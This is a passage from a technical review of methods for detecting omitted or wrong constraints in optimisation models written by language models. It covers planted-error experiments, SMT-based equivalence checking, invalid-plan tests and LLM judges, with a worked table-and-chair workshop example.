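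Xu and colleagues then compared the vendor's result at order levels of 30 and 80 units. The higher level should have cost the vendor more, but the vendor came out better off in the program's solution. Given this warning, the language model rewrote the formulation to charge the production cost on the units shipped. The rewritten program matched the reference exactly, while the version repaired with code inspection alone was off by 89.9%.

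Direction can also be misleading, because a vendor with too much stock may really save money by shipping more when storage is expensive. In Xu and colleagues' system, the language model uses this check as supporting evidence to determine whether to repair a program, whereas failing some of the other checks makes a repair compulsory.

On 40 test scenarios, 66% of the programs matched the reference objective with only basic checks that they ran and returned a solution. Adding the exchange with the retailer's program, along with code inspection and repair, raised this to 80%, and reusing lessons from earlier scenarios raised it to 93%. Little can be learned about omitted constraints from these figures, because Xu and colleagues put them in the same category as constraints with a missing index or a wrong sum and give no count for any of the three.

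## An experiment that deleted constraints on purpose

Li and Hai planted errors in 326 correct linear models from the NL4OPT benchmark and measured how often each type of error left the optimal value unchanged. They made up to three faulty versions of each model for each type of error, with one error per version. Deleting a constraint left the optimal value unchanged in 42% of cases, a higher share than for any other type of error. Failure counts and audits don't measure this share, because they start from whatever errors language models happen to make.

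| Planted error | Faulty versions | Optimal value unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | 846 | 42% |
| Hard-coded coefficient | 755 | 36% |
| Hard-coded limit | 709 | 34% |
| Two products' figures swapped in a constraint | 720 | 33% |
| A number multiplied by ten | 750 | 30% |
| Term missing from the objective | 647 | 15% |
| Two limits swapped | 693 | 12% |
| Reversed inequality | 849 | 5% |
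| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 326 | 1% |

Hard-coding means writing a fixed number into the model instead of taking it from the data. These numbers must often have been wrong, because correct ones would never have changed the value.

Li and Hai also made two harmless changes to each model as controls, which brings the total to 6,947 versions. Adding a redundant constraint never changed the optimal value, while doubling the objective changed it in 95% of cases, although the best plan stayed the same.

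### Why the value often stays the same

In the workshop that makes tables and chairs, the labour and wood limits are binding and the demand limit is slack. The table shows the profit the solver returns when there is an error in one of these limits. The correct profit is $2,600.

| Limit | Deleted | Reversed | Multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Wood | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
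| Table demand | $2,600 | $2,200 | $2,600 |

Deleting the demand limit leaves the value unchanged, but reversing it changes the value because the workshop must then make at least 40 tables, which rules out the best plan. Reversing a binding limit usually has the same effect as deleting it. A reversed inequality therefore changes the value whether or not the limit is binding, apart from ties and limits whose shadow price is zero. This is consistent with the low share of 5%.

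Multiplying one of these limits by ten has the same effect as deleting it. But multiplying other numbers by ten can tighten a constraint. For example, if each table took 20 hours of labour instead of two, the best profit would fall to about $2,411. A slack constraint can become binding this way, which makes the error visible, whereas deleting a constraint never tightens anything. This is probably one reason the share is 30% for numbers and 42% for omissions. Another is that some of the altered numbers are profits or costs, which affect the value whenever the plan includes the product.

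Other errors are easier to notice for similar reasons. Swapping two limits raises one and lowers the other, so the value stays the same only if neither change matters. A missing profit usually goes unnoticed only if the plan leaves out that product. Maximising instead of minimising gives the same value only if every feasible plan is equally good.

The gap between omissions and wrong numbers may depend on the size of the error. A small error is less likely than a tenfold one to make a slack constraint bind, so small errors may leave the value unchanged more than 30% of the time.

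Li and Hai counted how often errors changed the value, but did not measure how much each error would cost in use. An omission that leaves the value unchanged may do no harm until the data change. For example, omitting the workshop's demand limit costs nothing while the profit on a table is $40, but costs $600 a week if the profit rises to $66. Swapping maximise and minimise almost always changes the value, but a workshop that followed the resulting plan would make nothing. The 42% is therefore evidence that omissions are hard to detect from the value, but not that they are the most expensive errors.

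### Binding constraints and the chance of detection

Software engineers call this method mutation testing. They plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests find them. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi had already applied it to optimisation models in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*. They prove that if d of a linear model's m constraints are binding, tests will detect a change to one randomly chosen constraint with probability at least d/m.

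In the proof, the chance of picking a binding constraint is d/m. The theorem assumes that the tests detect any change to a binding constraint, because the change makes the old best plan infeasible. That reasoning holds when a limit is tightened, for example from 8 to 7. Deleting a constraint cannot make the old plan infeasible, but it improves the optimal value if the constraint's shadow price is not zero, so a test that also checks the value will detect the deletion.

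In the workshop example, two of the five constraints bind, so deleting one at random changes the optimal value 40% of the time. If we choose only among the three that are not sign conditions, the value changes two times in three. Li and Hai's models have the sign conditions built in, so their study deleted only other constraints and does not show how often a missing sign condition would go unnoticed.

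The 42% figure also depends on how many variables and constraints the NL4OPT models have. A linear model with two variables and 20 constraints typically has two binding constraints, so 90% of deletions would leave its optimal value unchanged. In the earlier example of a company with 500 products and three resource limits, all three limits could bind, in which case deleting any one of them would normally change the optimal value.

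Zadorojniy and colleagues also argue that additional errors never make detection less likely, so a single error is the hardest test. Their proof assumes that a second error cannot hide the first, but the workshop example shows that it can. Without the labour limit, the solver reports a profit of $2,800. If someone also enters the demand limit as 20 instead of 40, the solver returns the correct answer of 20 tables and 60 chairs, with a profit of $2,600.

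Zadorojniy and colleagues had language models write tests for 97 problems from the NLP4LP benchmark, using the problem descriptions. The tests detected 76% of the planted changes when OpenAI's o1-preview handled every step, and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the optimisation model used to check the tests. The researchers then ran the tests on nine optimisation models from a separate run. The tests rejected both faulty models, one of which lacked a whole-number condition, but also rejected two of the seven correct ones. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate for omissions.

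### Setting a resource to zero

Li and Hai designed tests based on the role of each number in the description, such as a capacity, a minimum requirement or a cost. One test sets a resource to zero. If this makes the correct problem infeasible, a formulation that still has a feasible plan must either omit that limit or state it incorrectly.

Suppose the workshop has a contract to make at least 10 chairs a week. It cannot make them without wood, so when we set the wood to zero in the reference formulation, a solver finds it infeasible. This certifies that the test is valid. We then set the wood to zero in the formulation under test. If the solver can still plan 10 chairs because the wood limit is missing, we know the formulation is wrong.

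The test needs a requirement that cannot be met without the resource. If the workshop has no contract to fulfil, it can always make nothing, so no limit has a certificate.

| Contract | No wood | No labour | No demand for tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| At least 10 chairs | Impossible | Impossible | Feasible |
| At least 10 tables | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

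With the chair contract, the test can detect a missing wood or labour limit but not a missing demand limit, which optimal-value matching also misses. With the table contract, it can detect all three. A similar test checks for missing requirements by raising them to a huge number. If the contract were for a million tables, a correct formulation would become infeasible, but one without the contract would not.

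Unlike ReLoop's, these tests use no threshold, so they raise no false alarms on correct models. They caught all 270 omissions for which Li and Hai had a certificate for the deleted constraint. Together with Li and Hai's other tests, they caught 42.9% of all 846 omissions. Li and Hai's version of ReLoop's test flagged 86.8% of the omissions, but it also flagged more than half of the unaltered models, so it would have given some of those warnings even if no constraint had been deleted.

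One of the other tests works even without a contract. It makes a product use an enormous amount of a resource, which should have the same effect as banning the product. If a table took a million hours of labour, the correct workshop model would give a plan of almost nothing but chairs, worth about $2,400. A model without the labour limit would still give $2,800, because the hours would not affect its result. Banning tables in that model gives $2,400, and the mismatch shows that the labour limit is missing. This test does not help detect a missing demand limit, because that limit involves no such usage figure.

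The tests can also detect errors that leave the optimal value unchanged. Across eight of the error types, 1,321 faulty versions had the correct optimal value, and the tests caught 40.4% of them.

### Why a deleted constraint leaves no trace

A company that asks a language model for a new formulation has no reference formulation to supply the certificate. When Li and Hai repeated the experiment using only the contents of the model under test, they caught none of the omissions, because a deleted constraint isn't there to respond when its number changes. They still caught 49.6% of the reversed inequalities, since a reversed constraint remains in the model and can respond in the wrong direction.

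The cheapest depot plan for the bakery chain costs $2,760 a week and uses a depot called Brook. When Li and Hai deleted the constraint that allows Brook to make deliveries only if it operates, the cost fell to $2,150, and none of their tests raised a warning. The difference of $610 is exactly Brook's weekly operating cost, which the faulty plan leaves out even though it uses Brook. Li and Hai note that running the model would catch this error, but that is true only if someone has the correct cost for comparison.

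The description can still help reveal a missing constraint when the model contains no trace of it. In Li and Hai's full system, a language model first lists the numbers in the description and their roles, and the system then rejects any formulation that omits a listed number other than a percentage. This check could reveal a missing wood limit, because the figure of 80 boards would not appear in the formulation. It would not help with a requirement that has no number, such as a vehicle's return to its depot. The test in which no omissions were caught did not include this check.

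The language model can also misread a number's role, which makes the tests raise false alarms. On NL4OPT, a small language model wrote 562 formulations with the right optimal value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. A review by a language model and human auditors concluded that 119 of those flagged were faithful to the description. A stricter rule about when to apply the tests reduced the flagged formulations from 155 to 13, but also reduced the share of wrong formulations that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

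### Submitting a plan that breaks one rule

*Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) checks for a missing constraint by testing the formulation with a plan that violates only that constraint. A correct formulation must reject the plan. In the workshop, we could test a plan for 45 tables and 5 chairs, which uses 95 hours and 50 boards but exceeds the demand limit. A formulation without the demand limit would accept this plan, so the test would expose the omission without a contract, even though the formulation reports the correct profit of $2,600.

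Luo and colleagues apply this to delivery routes. Starting from a valid plan, they remove a customer, cut a loop off from the depot, or deliver a parcel before its pickup. To test a capacity limit, they move a customer to another vehicle and adjust the capacity so that only the original plan is valid. In one example, the move changes the two vehicles' loads from 14.5 and 16.1 units to 18.0 and 12.6, and they set the capacity to 17.48. They also submit the valid plan to find any constraints that wrongly exclude it.

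Each invalid plan breaks only one rule because the test would otherwise be inconclusive. If a plan broke both a vehicle's capacity and distance limits, a formulation without the capacity limit would still reject it for exceeding the distance limit.

Luo and colleagues used the method on programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 7,347 programs with the right optimal value, 550 failed the check, 450 of them because of omissions. Of those 450, 268 accepted a plan that skipped a customer or contained a loop cut off from the depot. Another 56 lacked a proper limit on delivery times, and 30 lacked one on vehicle capacity.

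So at least 6% of the programs with the right value had an omission that no researcher had planted. This is consistent with Li and Hai's 42%, which is the share of planted omissions that left the value unchanged. If language models rarely omit a constraint, few programs with the right value will lack one, even if value matching misses many of the omissions that occur.

The check also improved training. A small model trained with it solved 93% of 700 routing problems, and one trained without it solved 89%. But Luo and colleagues scored those answers by optimal value, so the gain does not show whether the small model omits fewer slack constraints. Their method needs a reference program and an expert to design suitable violations for each family of problems. That effort may be worthwhile for a delivery company that generates thousands of similar models, but less so for a single unusual planning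 problem.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether the formulation matches the description without a reference. Li and Hai compared several such judges with the automatic tests on 60 correct models and 132 altered ones, 12 for each of the eleven types of change.

| Method | Altered models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0% |
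| ReLoop's tests, reimplemented | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The strongest judge found far more errors than Li and Hai's tests, even though the tests used a reference formulation. Of the 132 altered models, 24 were harmless controls. Among the other 108, the five-answer judge caught 105 errors and the tests caught 63, only one of which the judge missed. The comparison of false alarms is biased towards the tests, because Li and Hai chose the 60 correct models from those that had already passed them. However, the tests identify the number that led to the failure and the rule the model broke, whereas a judge gives an opinion that someone has to check.

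Only 12 of the 132 altered models have an omitted constraint, and Li and Hai don't report the judges' results on those separately. A judge could therefore score well overall and still do poorly on omissions.

False alarms were more common when DeepSeek-V4-flash judged 5,769 formulations written by a small language model. It rejected 96.5% of the wrong formulations, but also 35.6% of those with the right optimal value. Some of the latter may have been defective despite having the right value.

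In the smaller comparison, most of the false alarms from the DeepSeek-V4-flash judges flagged formulations for allowing fractions instead of requiring whole numbers. The reference formulations did not require whole numbers either, but the judges may have been right. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers and operations research experts wrote the objective and constraints for each problem. Li and Hai solved these formulations for 207 test problems and matched the published answers on 189, but on 71 of those they had to restrict the variables to whole numbers first. The official formulations of those 71 problems seem to omit an implicit whole-number constraint that the official answers assume.

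The other 18 formulations did not match the published answers, whether or not the variables had to be whole numbers. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that at least 26.4% of the original NL4OPT data contains errors. Such errors matter most for the judges, who compare a formulation with its description. They matter less for the 42%, because Li and Hai compared each altered model with its own original. But if many of the originals are missing whole-number conditions, restoring them could change that share. When variables must be whole, deleting a slack constraint can change the optimal value.

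## Comparing all the decisions that two models allow

Luo and colleagues' invalid delivery plans expose missing constraints, but an expert has to design them for each family of problems. Zhang and colleagues' system, ORSMT, searches for such a plan automatically. It compares two optimisation models by checking whether one allows a decision that the other forbids. The search covers the whole feasible region, so it can find a missing constraint even if that constraint is slack at the optimum.

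### Searching for a decision that only one model allows

Two models describe the workshop that makes tables and chairs. Model A includes all the workshop's limits, and model B omits the demand limit of 40 tables. Both return 20 tables and 60 chairs, for $2,600. To find a plan that B allows and A forbids, we look for one that satisfies every constraint in B and breaks at least one in A.

We can check each of A's constraints to see whether a plan that B allows could break it. B has the same 100-hour labour limit, wood limit and sign conditions as A, so no plan that B allows can break those. But a plan for 50 tables and no chairs uses 100 hours and 50 boards, which satisfies B and breaks A's demand limit of 40 tables. The models therefore differ, and B is missing the demand limit. In the other direction, B allows every plan that A allows, because A contains every constraint in B.

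ORSMT gives these questions to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Unless it runs out of time, the solver either finds such a decision or proves that none exists.

Some missing constraints make no difference. Suppose model A also had a floor-space limit of 50 tables. The labour limit and y ≥ 0 already imply it, since half of 2x + y ≤ 100 plus half of −y ≤ 0 gives x ≤ 50. Deleting the floor-space limit therefore allows no new plans, and ORSMT correctly finds no difference. Deleting the demand limit would allow new plans, even though that limit is slack at the best plan. Zhu and Xu keep multipliers like these two halves as a certificate, so that a separate program can check the proof with simple arithmetic. ORSMT instead relies on the SMT solver's result.

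If the feasible regions are equal, ORSMT looks for two decisions that the objectives rank differently. Doubling every profit passes this test because the ranking stays the same, but entering only the table profit in cents fails it. A formulation may contain helper variables, such as the number of unused labour hours. ORSMT compares only the decision variables that both models share, and counts a plan as allowed if some values of the helper variables satisfy the model's constraints.

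The comparison applies to only one set of data. If customers would buy up to 60 tables, the labour limit would make the demand limit redundant, and models A and B would match. If demand fell to 30 tables the following week, B would still allow 50. *FLARE* (2026) stresses the difference between checking one instance and checking a formulation for all data, and uses language models to help prove the more general claim.

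Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in reference formulations to see how many of them optimal-value matching would miss. It missed 53.5% of the 2,619 deleted constraints whose removal enlarged the feasible region. Li and Hai's figure was 42%, and they did not exclude deletions that make no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' test, matching missed a larger share of altered coefficients (62.7%) and of removed whole-number conditions (63.6%), which are also omitted constraints. Li and Hai found wrong numbers easier to detect than omissions, but the wrong numbers they tested were tenfold errors.

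### Differences between the mathematics and the code

ORSMT's main use is to compare a language model's written mathematics with its solver code. Zhang and colleagues gave 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks to six Qwen2.5 language models from 2024, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model produced one output per problem, 18,204 in total. ORSMT intercepted the code when it called the solver, after all its loops had run, and compared the resulting optimisation model with the written mathematics.

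The mathematics and code matched in 7,867 outputs and differed in 1,905. ORSMT gave no result for the other 8,432, mostly because the code failed or either the mathematics or the code was missing. The share of outputs with a proven difference fell from 33.2% for the smallest language model to 3.4% for the largest, so today's leading models may well make this mistake less often.

One problem concerns a factory that makes boats, planes, trains and trucks from limited wood and steel. The mathematical model requires at least as many planes as boats, but the code requires at least as many boats as planes. The best plan makes 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfies both constraints, so both models return the correct value of 623. ORSMT used two small plans to prove that the models differ. Only the mathematical model allows a plan of one plane, and only the code allows a plan of one boat and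 one train.

Zhang and colleagues compared individual constraints in 951 of the 1,905 differing outputs. The code omitted at least one written constraint in 415 of them and added at least one in 546. Neither problem occurred in 256 outputs, so 266 had both, as happens when the code reverses an inequality. The 415 are 44% of the outputs compared, but this is not a general rate of omission, because the comparison included only outputs in which ORSMT had already shown that the mathematics and code differed.

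The code allowed decisions that the mathematics forbade in 1,114 of the 1,905 differing outputs, and forbade decisions that the mathematics allowed in 1,232. The first kind of difference is more dangerous for a planner who reviews only the mathematics, because the solver can return a plan that breaks a rule the planner has read and approved.

ReLoop's execution check gave a result for 1,109 of those 1,114 outputs and passed 1,090, as a missing constraint rarely stops a program from running. ReLoop's other tests, which change numbers in the data, gave a result for only 375 of the 1,905 differing outputs and flagged 324 of those 375. They also flagged 369 outputs whose mathematics and code matched.

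Opt-Verifier's structural check, which relies on a language model's judgment, flagged 1,656 of the 1,905 differing outputs and 4,576 of the 7,867 matching ones. Zhang and colleagues count the 4,576 as false positives, but some of those warnings may be justified, because the mathematics and code can match each other and still misrepresent the problem.

### Repairing a mismatch

ORSMT can repair a mismatch without a language model by mechanically generating new code from the mathematics or, if the mathematics is unusable, new mathematics from the code. These repairs raised the number of matching outputs from 7,867 to 15,724, although 1,717 of the newly matched models allow no decision.

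A mechanical repair can also copy an omission from the mathematics into the code. If the workshop's demand limit is in the code but missing from the mathematics, generating new code from the mathematics removes a correct constraint. Some of the 546 outputs with extra constraints in the code may likewise have mathematics that omits a correct constraint.

The full system also has a language model revise faulty programs, then checks each proposed revision before accepting it. The table shows the results for all 18,204 outputs.

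| Outcome | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| Right optimal value | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Both | 25.2% | 40.2% |

The share of matching outputs with the right value fell from 58% before repair to 46% afterwards, so a match became weaker evidence that the model was right.

In a separate test on the 1,905 differing outputs, one ORSMT revision followed by mechanical reconstruction made the mathematics and code match in 84.4% of cases. Revisions based on ReLoop's feedback did so in 5.7% and those based on Opt-Verifier's in 3.6%. Much of this gap arises because ORSMT generates one version from the other. When Zhang and colleagues counted only matching outputs with the right value, and let ORSMT choose among five revised programs, the figures were much closer, at 50.9% for ORSMT, 49.4% for Opt-Verifier and 44.8% for ReLoop. The difference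 between ORSMT and Opt-Verifier could be due to chance.

The revisions also introduced new omissions. Of the 951 outputs with complete comparisons, 415 had code that lacked a constraint from the original mathematics before revision. That number rose to 462 with ORSMT's feedback, 523 with ReLoop's and 544 with Opt-Verifier's. ORSMT's final checks come after this stage, and some of the lost constraints may already have been wrong.

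### Requirements missing from both

In the tour-package problem, both the mathematics and the code lacked the quality requirements, so only a comparison with the original text could reveal the omission. ORSMT did find a difference between the two, because the mathematics had one of the two capacity limits and the code had both. Adding the second limit to the mathematics made them match, but the best plan was still to run no tours.

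ORSMT checks a model against the text by representing each requirement as a condition for when it applies, an obligation, and the passage that supports it. For the sentence "a closed warehouse ships nothing", the condition is that the warehouse is closed and the obligation is that its shipments are zero. The SMT solver then looks for a decision that the model allows and that meets the condition but breaks the obligation. If the same decision does this in both the mathematics and the code, both lack the requirement, and ORSMT can point to the sentence that states it.

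The difficult step is translating the sentences into formal requirements. These can come from a benchmark's reference formulation, but for ordinary text ORSMT works only from proposed requirements that still need review. If ORSMT cannot translate a sentence, it leaves the verdict undecided.

Zhang and colleagues audited 654 pairs of mathematics and code against 4,614 formal requirements. They proved that 293 pairs met all their requirements and that 54 broke a requirement stated in the source. Another 75 broke only symmetry conditions, such as using truck 1 before truck 2, which modellers add to stop a solver from treating interchangeable plans as different. The remaining 232 pairs, or 35%, were undecided. The audit covered less than 4% of all outputs.

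Where formal requirements are unavailable, a language model can compare the optimisation model with the description. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 1,452 optimisation models, of which 576 had the wrong optimal value. When asked for one overall verdict, the language model flagged only 20 models. In a second review, it had to quote the sentence behind each constraint and list every requirement that no constraint implemented. It then flagged 410 of the 576 models with the wrong value, but also 373 of the 876 with the right one. After revision and a further check, ORSMT adopted 231 new versions, of which 174 had the right value, compared with 134 before.

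None of this supplies a requirement missing from the description. ORSMT has no sentence to translate for such a rule, so the check covers it only if a reference formulation happens to include it.

### Comparing with a reference formulation

An expert's reference formulation can contain rules that the description leaves out, so comparing a model with it can reveal that the model lacks those rules, depending on what the method compares.

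*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) compares optimal decisions. A language model proposes how the variables in two formulations correspond, and the system then translates an optimal decision from one formulation and checks that it is optimal in the other. The workshop model without its demand limit passes, because its plan for 20 tables and 60 chairs is also the best plan in the reference. If a table earned $66, the faulty model would return 50 tables, which the reference forbids, so the check would fail. The paper's test on omissions deleted only constraints that were binding at the optimum, so it does not show how the method handles slack ones.

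A formal proof that two models are equivalent can also miss an omitted constraint if it compares only the best decisions. *SOVER* defines one kind of equivalence in which the best decisions of one formulation correspond to those of the other. The workshop models with and without the demand limit satisfy this definition, although only the model without the limit allows 50 tables.

*ORGEval* compares the written structure instead. It turns each model into a graph with a node for every variable and constraint, joined by lines labelled with the coefficients. Two models count as equivalent only if their graphs are the same apart from names and order. The model without the demand limit has one node too few, so *ORGEval* rejects it whether or not the limit is slack. It does not need to solve the model, and took an average of 32 seconds on problems that no solver had yet solved. A later version,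 *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* (2026), gives a condition, checkable by a program, under which the comparison is provably exact.

However, *ORGEval* also rejects a model that lacks only a redundant constraint, such as the workshop's floor-space limit. Zhu and Xu found that their own implementation of the method rejected 51 of 233 pairs whose feasible regions they had proved equal, although some of those pairs may have had different objectives. The best language models in *ORGEval*'s benchmark scored only 54.82%, and some of their failures may have been harmless differences in how they wrote the mathematics.

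Zhang and colleagues implemented these approaches themselves and compared them on 562 pairs of models that they had proved different and 787 pairs that they had proved equivalent.

| What the method compares | Different pairs detected | Equivalent pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 56% | 18% |
| Optimal decision | 64% | 23% |
| Graph structure | 100% | 63% |

The high rate of false alarms from comparing graph structure partly reflects the choice of test cases. The method accepted 288 equivalent pairs, the same as the number in which Zhang and colleagues had only renamed or reordered parts of the model. Many of the other equivalent pairs had a duplicated or rescaled constraint, which the method treats as a difference by design.

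All these methods inherit the omissions in the reference. The official NL4OPT formulations, for example, often seem to lack whole-number conditions. A language model that correctly added these conditions would fail *ORGEval*'s comparison, because the graph also records each variable's type.

### Asking a language model about simpler cases

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the problem description. A language model writes up to ten candidate programs. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three plans that satisfy the other constraints: one within the limit, one exactly at it and one that breaks it. A language model then judges from the description whether each plan is allowed. In a second check, the system hides the optimal values of some variables and asks the language model to work them out. The system selects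 the program whose results agree most often with the language model's answers.

These questions can reveal a wrong constraint, but none is designed to find a missing one. Suppose a program for the workshop lacks the demand limit, and the solver picks the most profitable plan each time. The four plans at or within the labour and wood limits all have about 20 tables and 60 chairs, and the language model accepts them. The plan that breaks the labour limit has 80 tables, and the plan that breaks the wood limit has 100 chairs. The language model correctly rejects both, so the faulty program passes every question about its constraints. If a table earned $66, some of the supposedly valid plans would have about 50 tables, and checking them carefully against the description would expose the omission.

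Abdul Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not cover parts of the description that a program ignores. In one case, bus crews must work eight hours without a break, which covers two consecutive four-hour periods. They say the program treated each period separately and passed because the language model made the same mistake when answering the questions. The program's total of 150 workers is also the correct minimum. Periods two, four and six need 70, 50 and 30 workers, and nobody can cover two of them, so at least 150 workers are needed, and a valid schedule exists with that number.

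With GPT-4o, the method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.6% with direct prompting to 65.5%. Programs that passed every check gave the right answer 91.5% of the time on average, but only about a third of the right answers came from such programs. With DeepSeek-R1, programs that passed every check were right 78.5% of the time on average, and they produced just under a quarter of the right answers.

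This approach can catch some unstated requirements, because the language model's instructions include testing implicit constraints as well as explicit ones. In the reservoir problem, a language model could reject a plan that sends 10 units of water into a reservoir and only 4 out. But if the workshop's only van can deliver 15 tables a week and nobody has mentioned that limit, the language model has no basis for rejecting a plan for 20.
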